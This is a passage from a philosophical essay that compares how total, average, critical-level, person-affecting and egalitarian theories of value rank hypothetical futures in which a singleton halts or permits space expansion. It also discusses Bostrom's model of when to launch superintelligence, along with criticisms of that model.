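| Unequal expansion | about 8 × 10³⁰ | about 800 | about 8 × 10³⁰ |
| Crowded expansion | about 10³² | about 1 | about −9 × 10³² |
| Extinction | 0 | No later lives to average | 0 |

The table leaves out people who are alive today or have already died. They are too few to noticeably change any score except the one the average view gives to Extinction.

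On the total view, stopping is unacceptable whenever a better kind of expansion is possible. Halt is better only than Extinction. It has one ten-billionth of the value of Equal expansion, and an even smaller fraction of the value of the other two expanding futures.

That makes some alarming gambles look attractive. Suppose a singleton could choose Halt for certain, or take a gamble with a one in a billion chance of Equal expansion and otherwise extinction. The gamble has an expected value of 8 × 10²⁰, ten times the value of Halt, so a singleton that maximised expected total wellbeing would take it, almost certainly killing everyone. Forethought describes a similar choice between its common-sense utopia and a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, and says that views like this "can seem fanatical". Such cases are one motive for bounded views.

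A different problem arises if the universe already contains infinitely many happy people, because total wellbeing is then infinite whether or not anyone leaves Earth. Bostrom set this possibility aside in 2003. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) suggests a remedy that uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of many different sizes. Adding a finite amount of wellbeing then increases an infinite total by exactly that amount, so Equal expansion would still beat Halt by about 8 × 10²⁹. The theory needs much more work before it could apply to a physically realistic universe.

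### The Repugnant Conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view is that it ranks Crowded expansion, in which 10³² people have lives barely worth living, above Equal expansion, in which everyone has an excellent life. Crowded expansion's total is about 125 times as large. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) quotes his original version, which is that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

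Crowded expansion replaces the wonderful lives of Equal expansion with barely tolerable ones. Compared with Halt, however, it takes nothing from anyone, because everyone in Halt is still there at 80 and the extra people are glad to be alive. Greaves calls cases like this second one "mere additions". Anyone who thinks Crowded expansion is worse than Halt faces the awkward question of who or what it makes worse.

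Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, turned this into an argument for the total view. He started with a world of a million very happy people, each with a wellbeing of 100. In a second world, those people are at 101 and there are 99 million more people at 1. This seems better, since the original people gain and the new ones have lives worth living. In a third world, all 100 million people are at 3. That is better again, because total wellbeing, average wellbeing and equality are all higher. If each world is better than the one before, the third is better than the first, even though nobody in it has more than a slightly good life.

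We can do the same to Halt. First we raise everyone in it from 80 to 81 and add 10³² people at 1. Then we put everyone at 2. Anyone who accepts both steps has to prefer a universe of people at 2 to a small civilisation at 80.

An older version of the argument leaves the original people's wellbeing unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* notes that this version assumes we can always compare populations of different sizes. Someone might instead say that adding the new people makes the world neither better, worse nor exactly as good. This reply is much harder to defend against Huemer's version, which gives each original person an extra point of wellbeing. Some philosophers avoid the conclusion by saying that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Huemer replied that someone with such preferences could end up paying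 repeatedly to trade in a circle.

He also explained why people might feel repugnance even if the conclusion is true. They may picture themselves in each world and ask which they'd rather live in, which ignores how many other people get to live. They may underrate lives that are only slightly good. They are also bad at imagining large numbers and at seeing how small amounts add up. For example, a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if it were folded fifty times.

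This weakens the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion, but doesn't show that the conclusion is true. It may also explain why Halt feels about as good as Equal expansion, since we may not be able to tell a billion lives from a trillion by imagining them.

The objection has lost some of its force among specialists. Zuber and 28 colleagues signed a statement agreeing that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, though they disagreed about why. Late in life, Parfit himself said he had been mistaken to reject strong arguments just because their conclusions seemed implausible. Several formal proofs also each take a set of principles that most people would find compelling and show that no theory can satisfy them all. Greaves points out that accepting the Repugnant Conclusion and its close relatives would resolve the conflict in every one of these proofs.

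One of the reasons Zuber and colleagues mention is that the vast population in Parfit's example may never be possible, in which case a theory could imply the Repugnant Conclusion without recommending anything repugnant in practice. This is less reassuring in the case of space, because a singleton in control of 10²² stars might really have to choose between fewer excellent lives and more poor ones. The poor lives have the greater total if a life at welfare level 1 uses less than one eightieth of the resources of a life at level 80. In the test futures it uses about one ten-thousandth, so the larger population has a far greater total.

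### The average view

On the average view, Halt is as good as Equal expansion because average wellbeing is 80 in both, even though Equal expansion has ten billion times as many excellent lives. A singleton that cared only about average wellbeing could ban expansion without loss if settlers would live no better than people at home, and would have to ban it if they would live worse.

On the average view, a civilisation would need a reason to stop expanding if expansion made lives much better, as in Unequal expansion, where the average is 800. But a small civilisation whose 10¹⁸ members all had a welfare of 800 would score just as well, so space matters on this view only if its resources are necessary for better lives.

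The view is less attractive when applied to Extinction, whose score is the average wellbeing of everyone who has lived so far. If that average is above 1, the view implies that Extinction is better than Crowded expansion, even though Crowded expansion contains everyone in Halt and nobody in it has a life worth regretting.

The main objection to the average view is that it implies it can be better to add miserable people than a larger number of happy ones, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. The blog post *In Defense of Repugnance* gives an example that starts with a million people at 100. Adding a million people at −10, who wish they were dead, lowers the average to 45. Adding two million at +10, who are glad to be alive, lowers it to 40, which is worse on the average view. The same thing happens with the test futures. Adding another 10¹⁸ people at −10 to Halt gives an average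 of 35, far above the average in Crowded expansion. A singleton following the average view would rather fill its colonies with miserable people than with a much larger number of barely happy ones.

On the average view, strangers' welfare can also affect whether it's good to have children. Parfit complained that this makes research into ancient Egypt relevant to the decision, because the happier the Egyptians were, the more a new child may lower the average. Huemer noted that a remote society living now raises the same problem. For a civilisation deciding whether to expand, the strangers could include aliens it will never meet. If there are many aliens with a welfare of 200, adding settlers at 80 would make the universe worse on this view.

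Some philosophers have tried to keep the best parts of both theories with variable-value views, on which extra people count almost fully while the population is small, and less and less as it grows. This avoids the odd result that ten happy people are as good as ten billion. But if the value of extra people has already levelled off when a civilisation reaches 10¹⁸ lives, Halt and Equal expansion are again nearly equal in value. Greaves also shows that the standard version still implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

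### The critical-level view

With a critical level of 10, a person at 80 adds 70 to the value of the world, and a person at 1 takes away 9. Stopping at Halt instead of Equal expansion therefore loses almost as much as it does on the total view. But Halt is better than Crowded expansion, which scores about −9 × 10³² and is far worse than Extinction. A singleton that accepted this view would need to know how well settlers would live before deciding whether to let them go.

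A small difference in welfare could change the decision. If the distant people in Crowded expansion lived at 11 instead of 1, the future would score about +10³² and beat all the others in the table. This is a milder form of the Repugnant Conclusion: however many excellent lives we start with, enough lives just above the critical level are better. How mild it is depends on how good a life at the critical level is. If such a life is fairly good, the result may not seem repugnant.

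However, raising the critical level worsens a different problem, because more lives that are good for the people who live them then count as bad for the world. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) calls a sufficiently high critical level a "double-edged sword". The consequence Huemer considered worst is that, for any world of tormented people, a large enough world of people with barely good lives is worse.

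If 8 × 10³⁰ people lived in torment at −100, each would lower the value of the world by 110 on the critical-level view, for a total of −8.8 × 10³². The 10³² people whom Crowded expansion adds are all glad to be alive, but they lower the value of the world by slightly more. Huemer found this much harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion, and it is difficult to disagree. A singleton that used a critical level to avoid filling space with dull lives would have to accept that, in principle, filling it with people in agony could be better.

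Critical levels can also count against a halted future. In *Optimal longevity of a dynasty* (2024), an economic model of how long a family line should last, each generation below the critical level adds to a growing negative total. This doesn't happen in Halt only because everyone there has a wellbeing of 80. If stopping led to shortages or oppression, and wellbeing settled at 5, Halt would score −5 × 10¹⁸, and each further century would lower the score. Its people would still have lives worth living, but on this view it would be better for the civilisation to end soon than to last a billion years.

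## Person-affecting views: who is harmed if expansion stops, 2003–2026

A singleton that chooses Halt over Equal expansion prevents almost 10²⁸ excellent lives. On a person-affecting view it may still have wronged nobody, because the people who would have lived those lives never exist. Parfit described the underlying intuition as "what is bad must be bad for someone". Jan Narveson favoured making people happy but was neutral about making happy people. Both remarks appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*.

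People alive today who survive have a wellbeing of 80 in Halt and in all three expanding futures, so these four futures tie on the simplest person-affecting view. Extinction is worse because people alive today die early. On this view, all the loss comes in going from Halt to Extinction, whereas on the total view nearly all of it comes in going from Equal expansion to Halt.

### Which people count

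Person-affecting views agree that some possible people don't count, but they disagree about which ones.

- Presentism counts only people alive at the time of the choice.
- Necessitarianism counts only people who will exist under every option.
- Actualism counts everyone who does or will in fact exist.
- Comparativism looks at two futures at a time and counts only people who exist in both.

On all four views, a singleton that chose Halt over one of the expanding futures would have done nothing wrong. The views disagree in more complicated cases. Suppose that expansion would raise the wellbeing of everyone later born on Earth from 80 to 81, and that the same people would be born there either way. A necessitarian counts this as a gain for 10¹⁸ people, but a presentist ignores it because none of them is alive yet.

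Suppose the singleton can stay at home, settle space carefully so that the settlers have a welfare level of 800, or settle it carelessly so that the same settlers have a welfare level of 1. The settlers won't exist if the singleton stays at home, so a necessitarian has no reason to prefer careful settlement to careless settlement. A comparativist does, because the same people exist in both cases.

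Under actualism, the value of expanding depends on whether it happens. If the singleton expands, the settlers are real and their happiness counts in favour of expanding, at least if a good life can be better for someone than never existing. If it stays at home, there are no settlers to count, so it has no reason to regret that choice either.

Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who will live in agony, but few think it wrong not to create a happy one. The discussion so far does not capture this common belief, which philosophers call the asymmetry. In *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, Pummer describes one defence of it, which is that an act is wrong only if it gives someone a complaint. A child in agony has a complaint, but if nobody creates a happy child, there is no one to complain, even though that child might have been grateful to exist.

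Under the asymmetry, miserable new lives can count against expansion, but happy ones never count in its favour. If one settler in a billion had a miserable life, a civilisation the size of Equal expansion would contain 10¹⁹ miserable people, ten times the whole population of Halt. The asymmetry therefore breaks the tie in favour of stopping. The same reasoning also counts against Halt. If one life in a million went badly, Halt would contain 10¹² miserable people over a billion years, and a strict believer in the asymmetry would have to weigh them against the early deaths of 8 billion people in Extinction. A softer version lets happy new lives cancel out miserable ones but add nothing beyond that, which restores the tie.

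### What living people could gain from space

The tie also depends on the assumption, built into the test futures, that people alive today do equally well whether or not civilisation expands. Bostrom has given two reasons to doubt this assumption.

In 2003, Bostrom estimated that extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, if none of them could live long enough to benefit from other stars. He thought this loss comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but wouldn't override everything else. But he also thought it unwise to put the chance of radical life extension in our time below 1%. If some people alive now could live for billions of years with greatly expanded minds, even a small chance of that might be worth more to them than the rest of their lives.

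Ten years later, Bostrom argued that space could lengthen lives as well as add new ones. Once people can repair their bodies indefinitely, or live as software, the amount of life each person can have is proportional to the resources they control. A software mind can run slowly for a long time or quickly for a short time, so energy, rather than elapsed time, limits how much life it can have.

A rough calculation shows what is at stake for each person. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts for each of 8 billion people. That share is a quarter of the sunlight that reaches Earth and 4,000 times humanity's current power use. By Bostrom's 2003 estimates, it could run more than 10¹⁵ human minds. A civilisation confined to Earth's own sunlight would have only 25 million watts per person, though this is still about 17,000 times today's average. If the same 8 billion people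 divided up all 10²² accessible stars, each would get more than a trillion.

More resources might not make people better off. Bostrom noted in 2003 that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. But he thought advanced technology might offer better ways to turn resources into wellbeing, such as by extending lives and increasing mental powers.

If wellbeing rises in proportion to resources, each living person loses all but one part in 10²² of their possible wellbeing when expansion stops at the solar system. That is a greater proportional loss than choosing Halt over Equal expansion on the total view. If instead every tenfold increase in power adds the same amount of wellbeing, going from today's 1,500 watts per person to an equal share of the Sun takes 13 or 14 such increases, and reaching an equal share of every accessible star takes another 22. Most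 of the possible gain therefore lies outside the solar system even with these sharply diminishing returns. Living people would lose little from a halt only if wellbeing had a ceiling, or something close to one.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considered and rejected a low ceiling of this kind. On what he called the "full cup" view, a person who has lived for about seventy years gains little from living longer. He suspected that this view seems plausible because old age now brings illness, loneliness and poor prospects, and future medicine could remove at least the illness. He also cited a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that people still gain from living past seventy, but very weak evidence about someone who has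 lived for a million years. By then the person might have changed so much that the later years benefit someone new, whom a person-affecting view may not count.

Even if the argument from resources works, it doesn't support anything like Equal expansion, because every new settler would take a share that could have gone to someone alive today. The ideal future for the 8 billion people now living would be one in which they owned the universe and hardly anyone else existed.

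### Waiting while people die

Bostrom thought a ten-million-year delay worthwhile on the total view, but everyone alive today would die long before it ended. He therefore concluded in 2003 that someone with a person-affecting view has to balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first.

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom weighed the possibility that superintelligent AI might cure ageing against the possibility that it might kill everyone. He compared building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counted only the interests of people who already exist and left future generations for later work.

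In the simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they would have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for as long as they lived, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching now increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The limit falls to 33% if success would add only 20 years.

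A more realistic choice is how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *p*₀ be the risk today and *r* the rate at which it falls. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

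| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

The formula also implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), whatever the initial risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, they should launch when it reaches about 19%. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch at 69%, because too many of them would die waiting for it to fall further.

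These results depend heavily on how much people care about the distant future. If they discount future years at 3% a year and the risk never falls, the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to about 44%. Above that, they would do best never to launch. Bostrom also modelled people who value extra years less as their lives get longer, which usually makes some further waiting worthwhile.

People alive today also have conflicting interests. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better than it suits people who are young and comfortable. An effective treatment for ageing that didn't need superintelligence would make waiting much less harmful for everyone. Bostrom gave the example of a 90% fall in age-related decline within five years. A 50-year delay would then carry no more risk of death than a delay of less than ten years does now.

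Even when the best wait is short, a singleton might never stop waiting. Bostrom compared this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. It can also happen without weakness of will, if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. After those decades, a new group is in charge and has its own reasons for delay. Competition would probably prevent this in a divided world, but a singleton has no competitors.

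None of this shows that people alive today need interstellar expansion. They could get the same medicine in a civilisation that never left the solar system, as long as the singleton stopped expansion but not research. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and someone who stayed on Earth with a life expectancy of 1,400 years would have roughly a one in 10³¹ chance of living that long. To benefit from distant galaxies without travelling to them, people alive today would have to live much longer than 1,400 years, perhaps as software with backup copies.

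### How much weight the view can bear

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom was appalled by the paper. He objected that it leaves out future generations, whom he and many others care about, and replaces people's actual preferences with a calculation of their wellbeing. He also thought at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk. He suspected that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000.

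In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Another critic argued that if earlier generations had applied the paper's reasoning, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity might well have died out long ago.

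Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thought it worth studying as one part of a more plausible view, or as one faction in a "moral parliament" in which different theories share influence. Another participant objected to critics who had called the view selfish, arguing that it isn't obvious that creating happy people is the altruistic thing to do while others are suffering.

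Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defended prioritizing the billions of people alive today. He observed that people almost never ask about the next several billion years when they debate anything other than AI. That fairly describes ordinary politics, but most political decisions don't put humanity's survival at risk.

Kulveit's objection matters for a halt because it gives living people a stake in what happens after they die. Someone who has spent their life working to get humanity to the stars loses something if a singleton forbids it, and someone who wants the stars left alone gains. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who based our duties to the future on a commitment to humanity as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects". Adams had in mind a more just society, science, the arts, and the lives of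 our children and grandchildren, all of which could continue in Halt for a billion years. This kind of concern therefore gives living people a strong reason to prevent extinction, but a much weaker one to insist on expansion.

### The non-identity problem

Each of us exists only because a particular egg met a particular sperm. If our parents had conceived a month later, or perhaps even a second later, the child would almost certainly have been someone else. Large public decisions affect who meets whom and when they have children, so they eventually change who exists. Parfit asked how many people could truly say they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

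In his best-known example, a community chooses to deplete its natural resources rather than conserve them. People are slightly better off for two centuries, and after that life is much worse. But the people who live then would never have existed if the community had chosen conservation. As long as their lives are worth living, the choice hasn't made any of them worse off. A person-affecting view then implies that depletion wasn't wrong, which is very hard to believe.

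A singleton that halts expansion could make the same choice by using up the solar system's resources so quickly that wellbeing rises slightly for two centuries and then falls from 80 to 20 for the next billion years. The simple person-affecting view that seemed to make halting harmless also implies that this halt is no worse than a well-run one, and is slightly better for the people alive when it begins.

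*The Nonidentity Problem* describes several replies. A few philosophers accept that such choices aren't wrong. Others argue that a choice can harm or wrong people without making them worse off, so someone born into needless poverty has a complaint even if they owe their existence to the policy that caused it. Others describe the people affected more loosely, so that a woman who waits until she can afford a child has made things better for "her first child", whoever that turns out to be. Some look instead at the chooser's motives.

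These replies can explain why a badly run halt is wrong, but they don't imply that settlers who never exist have a complaint. Counting those settlers requires an at least partly impersonal theory, on which a future can be worse without being worse for anyone. The total view is the standard example, and it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Some philosophers therefore combine the two kinds of theory, giving weight both to harm to particular people and to total wellbeing. How bad a halt is then depends on how much weight the total gets, though with 10²⁸ lives at stake, even a small fixed weight would outweigh everything else.

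### Can adding people be neutral?

The philosopher John Broome argued that adding a person can't simply leave a future as good as it was before. If it did, adding 10²⁸ settlers at welfare level 1 to Halt would produce a future exactly as good as Halt, and so would adding the same settlers at level 800. The two settled futures would then be equally good, even though the second is far better for every settler and worse for nobody.

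One way out is to deny that the futures are equally good. Adding the settlers might make things neither better nor worse, and not exactly as good either, in which case a singleton could still reasonably choose to halt. But this has the strange consequence that adding people who were supposed to make no difference can cancel out a real loss to people on Earth. Suppose that expansion lowers everyone on Earth from 80 to 79 and adds settlers at 800. This is surely better than leaving Earth's people at 80 and having the same settlers at 1, because the settlers gain so much. If it were also worse than Halt, then Halt would have to be better than the future with settlers at 1, which we have assumed it isn't. So lowering everyone on Earth to 79 doesn't make the future worse than Halt, as long as it comes with enough happy settlers.

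Person-affecting views don't always avoid the Repugnant Conclusion either. According to *Repugnance and replacement*, many of them accept it when there is a suitable third option. Huemer's three worlds show how. The first has a million people at welfare level 100. The second has those people at 101 and 99 million more at 1. The third has all 100 million at 3. If only the first and third worlds are available, a comparativist prefers the first because the original million do much better there. But if the second is also available, someone who compares the worlds one step at a time will prefer the second to the first, because it is better for the original million, and then choose the third over the second, because it has the same people with higher total welfare and more equality.

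### Sacrificing living people for expansion

Living people might lose if expansion stops, but expansion could also harm them. For example, a singleton might be able to settle the universe sooner by using the energy and materials that keep people on Earth alive.

On the total view, delaying Equal expansion by a year loses about 1.6 × 10²⁰ points of wellbeing. Eight billion whole lives at 80 points each total 6.4 × 10¹¹ points, about as much as an eighth of a second of delay loses. The total view therefore implies that it would be better to kill everyone on Earth if doing so brought settlement forward by a full second.

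Presentism and necessitarianism clearly reject a singleton killing the people on Earth and replacing them with better-off settlers, because the people on Earth already exist and lose nearly everything, while the settlers have no claim to be created. But *Repugnance and replacement* notes that many other consequentialist views, including many person-affecting ones, in principle endorse killing people against their will to replace them with far better-off beings, even if those killed would have had excellent lives. This can follow from a common way of handling the non-identity problem. If a happier child can replace a different, less happy child whom the parents might have had, it is not clear why a settler at welfare level 800 can't replace a person at level 80 whom the singleton kills. Someone who accepts the first replacement needs a separate reason to reject the second, such as a right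 not to be killed.

The conflict may be easier to avoid in practice. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Armstrong and Sandberg's most demanding launch plan uses six hours of that output, so leaving Earth its share would delay the launches by about 11 microseconds. In Equal expansion, that delay loses less than a ten-thousandth as much wellbeing as killing everyone on Earth would, so even a strict follower of the total view should leave them alone. But if the settlers are simulated minds in the numbers Bostrom estimated in 2003, each second of delay loses 10²⁹ lives. Eleven microseconds would then lose about 10²⁴ lives, and the total view would again favour taking Earth's sunlight.

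## Egalitarian views: equality of welfare and equality of power, from 2005

People who value equality have reason both to want a singleton and to fear one. In 2005 Bostrom suggested that a singleton formed in advance could prevent extreme inequality. But even if a singleton shares wealth fairly, nobody else has comparable power, which may be the most extreme inequality of power possible.

Wellbeing scores don't capture this worry. Everyone in Halt scores 80, whether they govern themselves or live under a machine that could do anything to them. So whether a halt looks fair depends partly on which kind of equality matters.

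### Equality, priority and the worst off

*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995) separated two beliefs that people often confuse. Telic egalitarians believe that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Prioritarians believe that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, regardless of how anyone else is doing, and they don't object to inequality as such. Parfit compared this with being up a mountain, where people find it hard to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived below them.

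The two beliefs have different implications when we compare Halt with Unequal expansion. Nobody in Halt would be worse off in Unequal expansion, but there would be a gap of 720 between them and the settlers. A telic egalitarian, unlike a prioritarian, has a reason to regret this gap.

Parfit compared only outcomes that contain the same people, so we need an extra assumption to apply the priority view to futures of different sizes. The simplest is to add up everyone's wellbeing after shrinking the high scores. Parfit didn't say how much to shrink them, but we can use square roots as an example. A life at 80 then counts for about 9, a life at 800 for about 28, and a life at 1 for 1. The four futures that avoid extinction rank in the same order as on the total view, with Halt last by an enormous margin. Crowded expansion is now about 1,100 times as good as Equal expansion, compared with 125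 times on the total view, so giving priority to the worse off makes the Repugnant Conclusion more extreme.

The priority view has more appeal when a singleton is choosing between people who will exist anyway. Suppose it can raise the welfare of either a billion settlers from 800 to 810 or a billion people on Earth from 80 to 85. On the total view, it should help the settlers, who gain twice as much. If the priority view takes the square root of each person's welfare, the gain on Earth counts for about 1.6 times as much as the settlers' gain.

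Maximin, the extreme version, gives absolute priority to the worst off. Parfit thought that the philosopher John Rawls held such a view, though Rawls applied it only to the basic structure of a society and combined it with equal liberty and equality of opportunity. If we apply maximin to whole futures, Halt, Equal expansion and Unequal expansion tie, because the worst-off people in each are at 80. Crowded expansion is worse because its worst-off people are at 1. A singleton that followed this rule couldn't add even one settler at 79 to Halt.

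Rawls's view is less clear on gains that go only to the better off and cost the worst off nothing. Parfit found three answers in Rawls's book: equality is preferable, the two outcomes are equally good, and the gains make things better. Parfit thought the last was Rawls's real view. Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know who they would turn out to be, and they would have no reason to block gains that might be theirs. On this reading, a follower of Rawls would not object to the gap in Unequal expansion.

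### Levelling down

Suppose a disaster in Unequal expansion reduces every settler's wellbeing from 800 to 80, and nobody on Earth gains anything. The disaster removes the inequality, so a telic egalitarian has to say that it made things better in one way. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. The standard example is a world in which half the people are blind, and someone makes it more equal by blinding the rest.

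A halt raises the same puzzle as levelling down, although it prevents better-off people from existing instead of making them worse off. The puzzle is how Unequal expansion could be worse than Halt, even in one way, if it is worse for nobody.

Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, traced the puzzle to the person-affecting idea, which he called the Slogan, that a situation can't be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone. He recalled a Princeton seminar where Parfit drew a population on the board, then drew it again with extra people whose lives were worth living. Several students said the second was worse because it was unequal. Parfit asked whom it was worse for. Temkin found the question crushing, but later decided that he had been "in the Slogan's grip".

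Temkin's main counterexample is an afterlife in which saints fare exactly as well as they deserve, but the wickedest murderers fare even better. This isn't worse for the saints or the murderers, but most people would think something about it is bad. If injustice can make a world worse without being worse for anyone, perhaps inequality can too.

This won't persuade people who think that nobody deserves to suffer. Parfit was one of them, but he still thought the comparison had some force. He rejected the idea that people can deserve to suffer because he thought they lack the kind of free will it requires, not because punishment may benefit nobody.

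Temkin added that prioritarians can't rely on the spirit of the Slogan either. They think giving ten points to a badly off person improves the world more than giving them to a well-off person, even though both would benefit equally. So prioritarians also judge outcomes by more than how much people gain or lose.

Temkin accepted that a world in which everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world in which half are, but he wouldn't blind anyone, because equality isn't all that matters. Parfit called egalitarians like him Moderate Egalitarians. They think that when inequality grows without making anyone worse off, the benefits always outweigh the loss of equality. This is less arbitrary than it may sound, because a large gap can open without harming anyone only if some people gain a great deal, so the loss and the benefit grow together.

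Moderates who count extra happy lives as a benefit would choose Unequal expansion over Halt, with some regret about the gap. They could still reject a version of it that made people on Earth worse off. In Parfit's example, they might prefer everyone at 100 to half at 70 and half at 200, even though the second outcome has the higher total. A Strong Egalitarian, who thinks inequality can make things worse overall even when it harms nobody, might choose Halt.

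Parfit (2012) later argued that Moderates don't escape the objection. He held that acceptable overall verdicts aren't enough, because a moral theory should also be right about which facts make outcomes better or worse.

Deontic egalitarians do escape it, because they object to inequality only when it involves wrongdoing. Parfit illustrated this with a "Divided World" in which two groups don't know about each other, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. Half the people are at 100 and half are at 200. A telic egalitarian might prefer everyone to be at 140, but a deontic egalitarian would not object to the inequality. Distant galaxies will eventually lose contact with one another and become a divided world of this kind.

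A singleton changes who is responsible for such gaps. Parfit quoted the philosopher David Gauthier, who thought that if somebody were distributing nature's assets, the shares should be as equal as possible. Gauthier had no objection to inequality that arises naturally. A singleton that allocates star systems is such a distributor, so it could make a gap unjust that would be nobody's fault in a scattered universe.

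Closing the gap in Unequal expansion might also require very little of the settlers. Raising everyone on Earth from 80 to 800 would take 7.2 × 10²⁰ points of wellbeing. If settlers could transfer wellbeing directly, each would have to give up less than a ten-millionth of a point. Real transfers would be harder, since goods have to cross space and people on Earth may not want the kind of mind that a life at 800 probably requires. Unless these obstacles prevent it from closing the gap, a singleton would need a very good justification for leaving it open.

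### Counting pairs of people

In *Positive Egalitarianism Reconsidered*, Arrhenius and Mosquera measured equality by looking at every pair of people in a population. Among *n* people there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Negative egalitarians think each unequal pair makes a population worse, and that a bigger gap makes it worse still. They give equal pairs no value. Positive egalitarians agree about unequal pairs, but think each equal pair makes the population better.

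| Future | Equal pairs | Unequal pairs | Gap in each unequal pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 5 × 10³⁵ | 0 | None |
| Equal expansion | 5 × 10⁵⁵ | 0 | None |
| Unequal expansion | 5 × 10⁵⁵ | 10⁴⁶ | 720 |
| Crowded expansion | 5 × 10⁶³ | 10⁵⁰ | 79 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | None |

For a negative egalitarian, Halt is as good as Equal expansion, and both are better than Unequal expansion, which adds 10⁴⁶ unequal pairs. Crowded expansion is the worst because its total inequality is about 1,100 times that of Unequal expansion. Its gaps are smaller, but it has far more of them.

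For a positive egalitarian, Equal expansion is far better than Halt because it has 10²⁰ times as many equal pairs. Unequal expansion is also likely to be far better than Halt, since it has five billion equal pairs for every unequal one. An unequal pair would have to matter more than five billion times as much as an equal pair to outweigh them. Egalitarians who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about whether expansion is good for equality.

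Arrhenius and Mosquera used a much smaller case to argue that equal pairs should count. Suppose there are two people, one at 10 and one at 20, and we add 998 people at 20. The number of unequal pairs rises from 1 to 999, but the number of equal pairs rises from 0 to 498,501. Many people would say that the larger population is closer to equality. The philosopher Shlomi Segall disagreed, because the worst-off person is now worse off than 999 others instead of one. His point is much stronger in Unequal expansion, where each person on Earth has 10¹⁸ equals and 10²⁸ people above them. Mosquera has proposed a version of egalitarianism that partly accounts for this by treating inequality as worse when it falls mainly on a few people.

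A common measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, gives the opposite impression. It is 0 when everyone is equal and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. In Unequal expansion it is about one ten-billionth, because almost everyone is a settler at 800. If half the people in Halt were at 70 and half at 90, the coefficient would be about 0.06. Adding the settlers at 800 would reduce it almost to zero without helping anyone on Earth, which is a good reason not to use it to judge expansion.

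Negative egalitarianism has a stranger problem when past people are counted. Parfit thought that the telic view most naturally covers everyone who ever lives, so on that view it is bad that Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than people today. Roughly 100 billion people have already lived, and most of them presumably had a wellbeing below 80. Each future person at 80 forms an unequal pair with nearly all of them. Halt then adds about 10²⁹ unequal pairs and Equal expansion adds about 10³⁹, so on negative egalitarianism Equal expansion is far worse than Halt, and Extinction is better than both. Equality may be only one value among several, but it is hard to see what complaint a Stone Age hunter could have about the happiness of someone born a million years later.

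*Why We Should be Negative about Positive Egalitarianism* discusses two problems with positive egalitarianism. The view seems to favour creating equally miserable people, because they form equal pairs. It also favours a vast, equal population with low wellbeing over a smaller, equal one with high wellbeing. Crowded expansion, for example, has 100 million times as many equal pairs as Equal expansion.

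A positive egalitarian could accept these results and say that other values outweigh them. They could also give less value to equality among badly off people, or cap the value that equality can contribute. But a cap also weakens the egalitarian case for expansion. If the value of equal pairs has levelled off by the time there are 5 × 10³⁵ of them, Equal expansion is hardly any better for equality than Halt.

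### A ruler who never interferes

Some egalitarians care less about how much wellbeing people have than about whether they can live together as equals. Their ideal, relational equality, is closely connected to an old idea of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates this idea with a well-meaning master who mostly leaves his slaves alone. If freedom is only the absence of interference, these slaves have a good deal of it, and a slave who learns to keep his master in a good mood becomes freer. Republicans (in the philosophical sense) reject both conclusions. They think the slaves are unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked.

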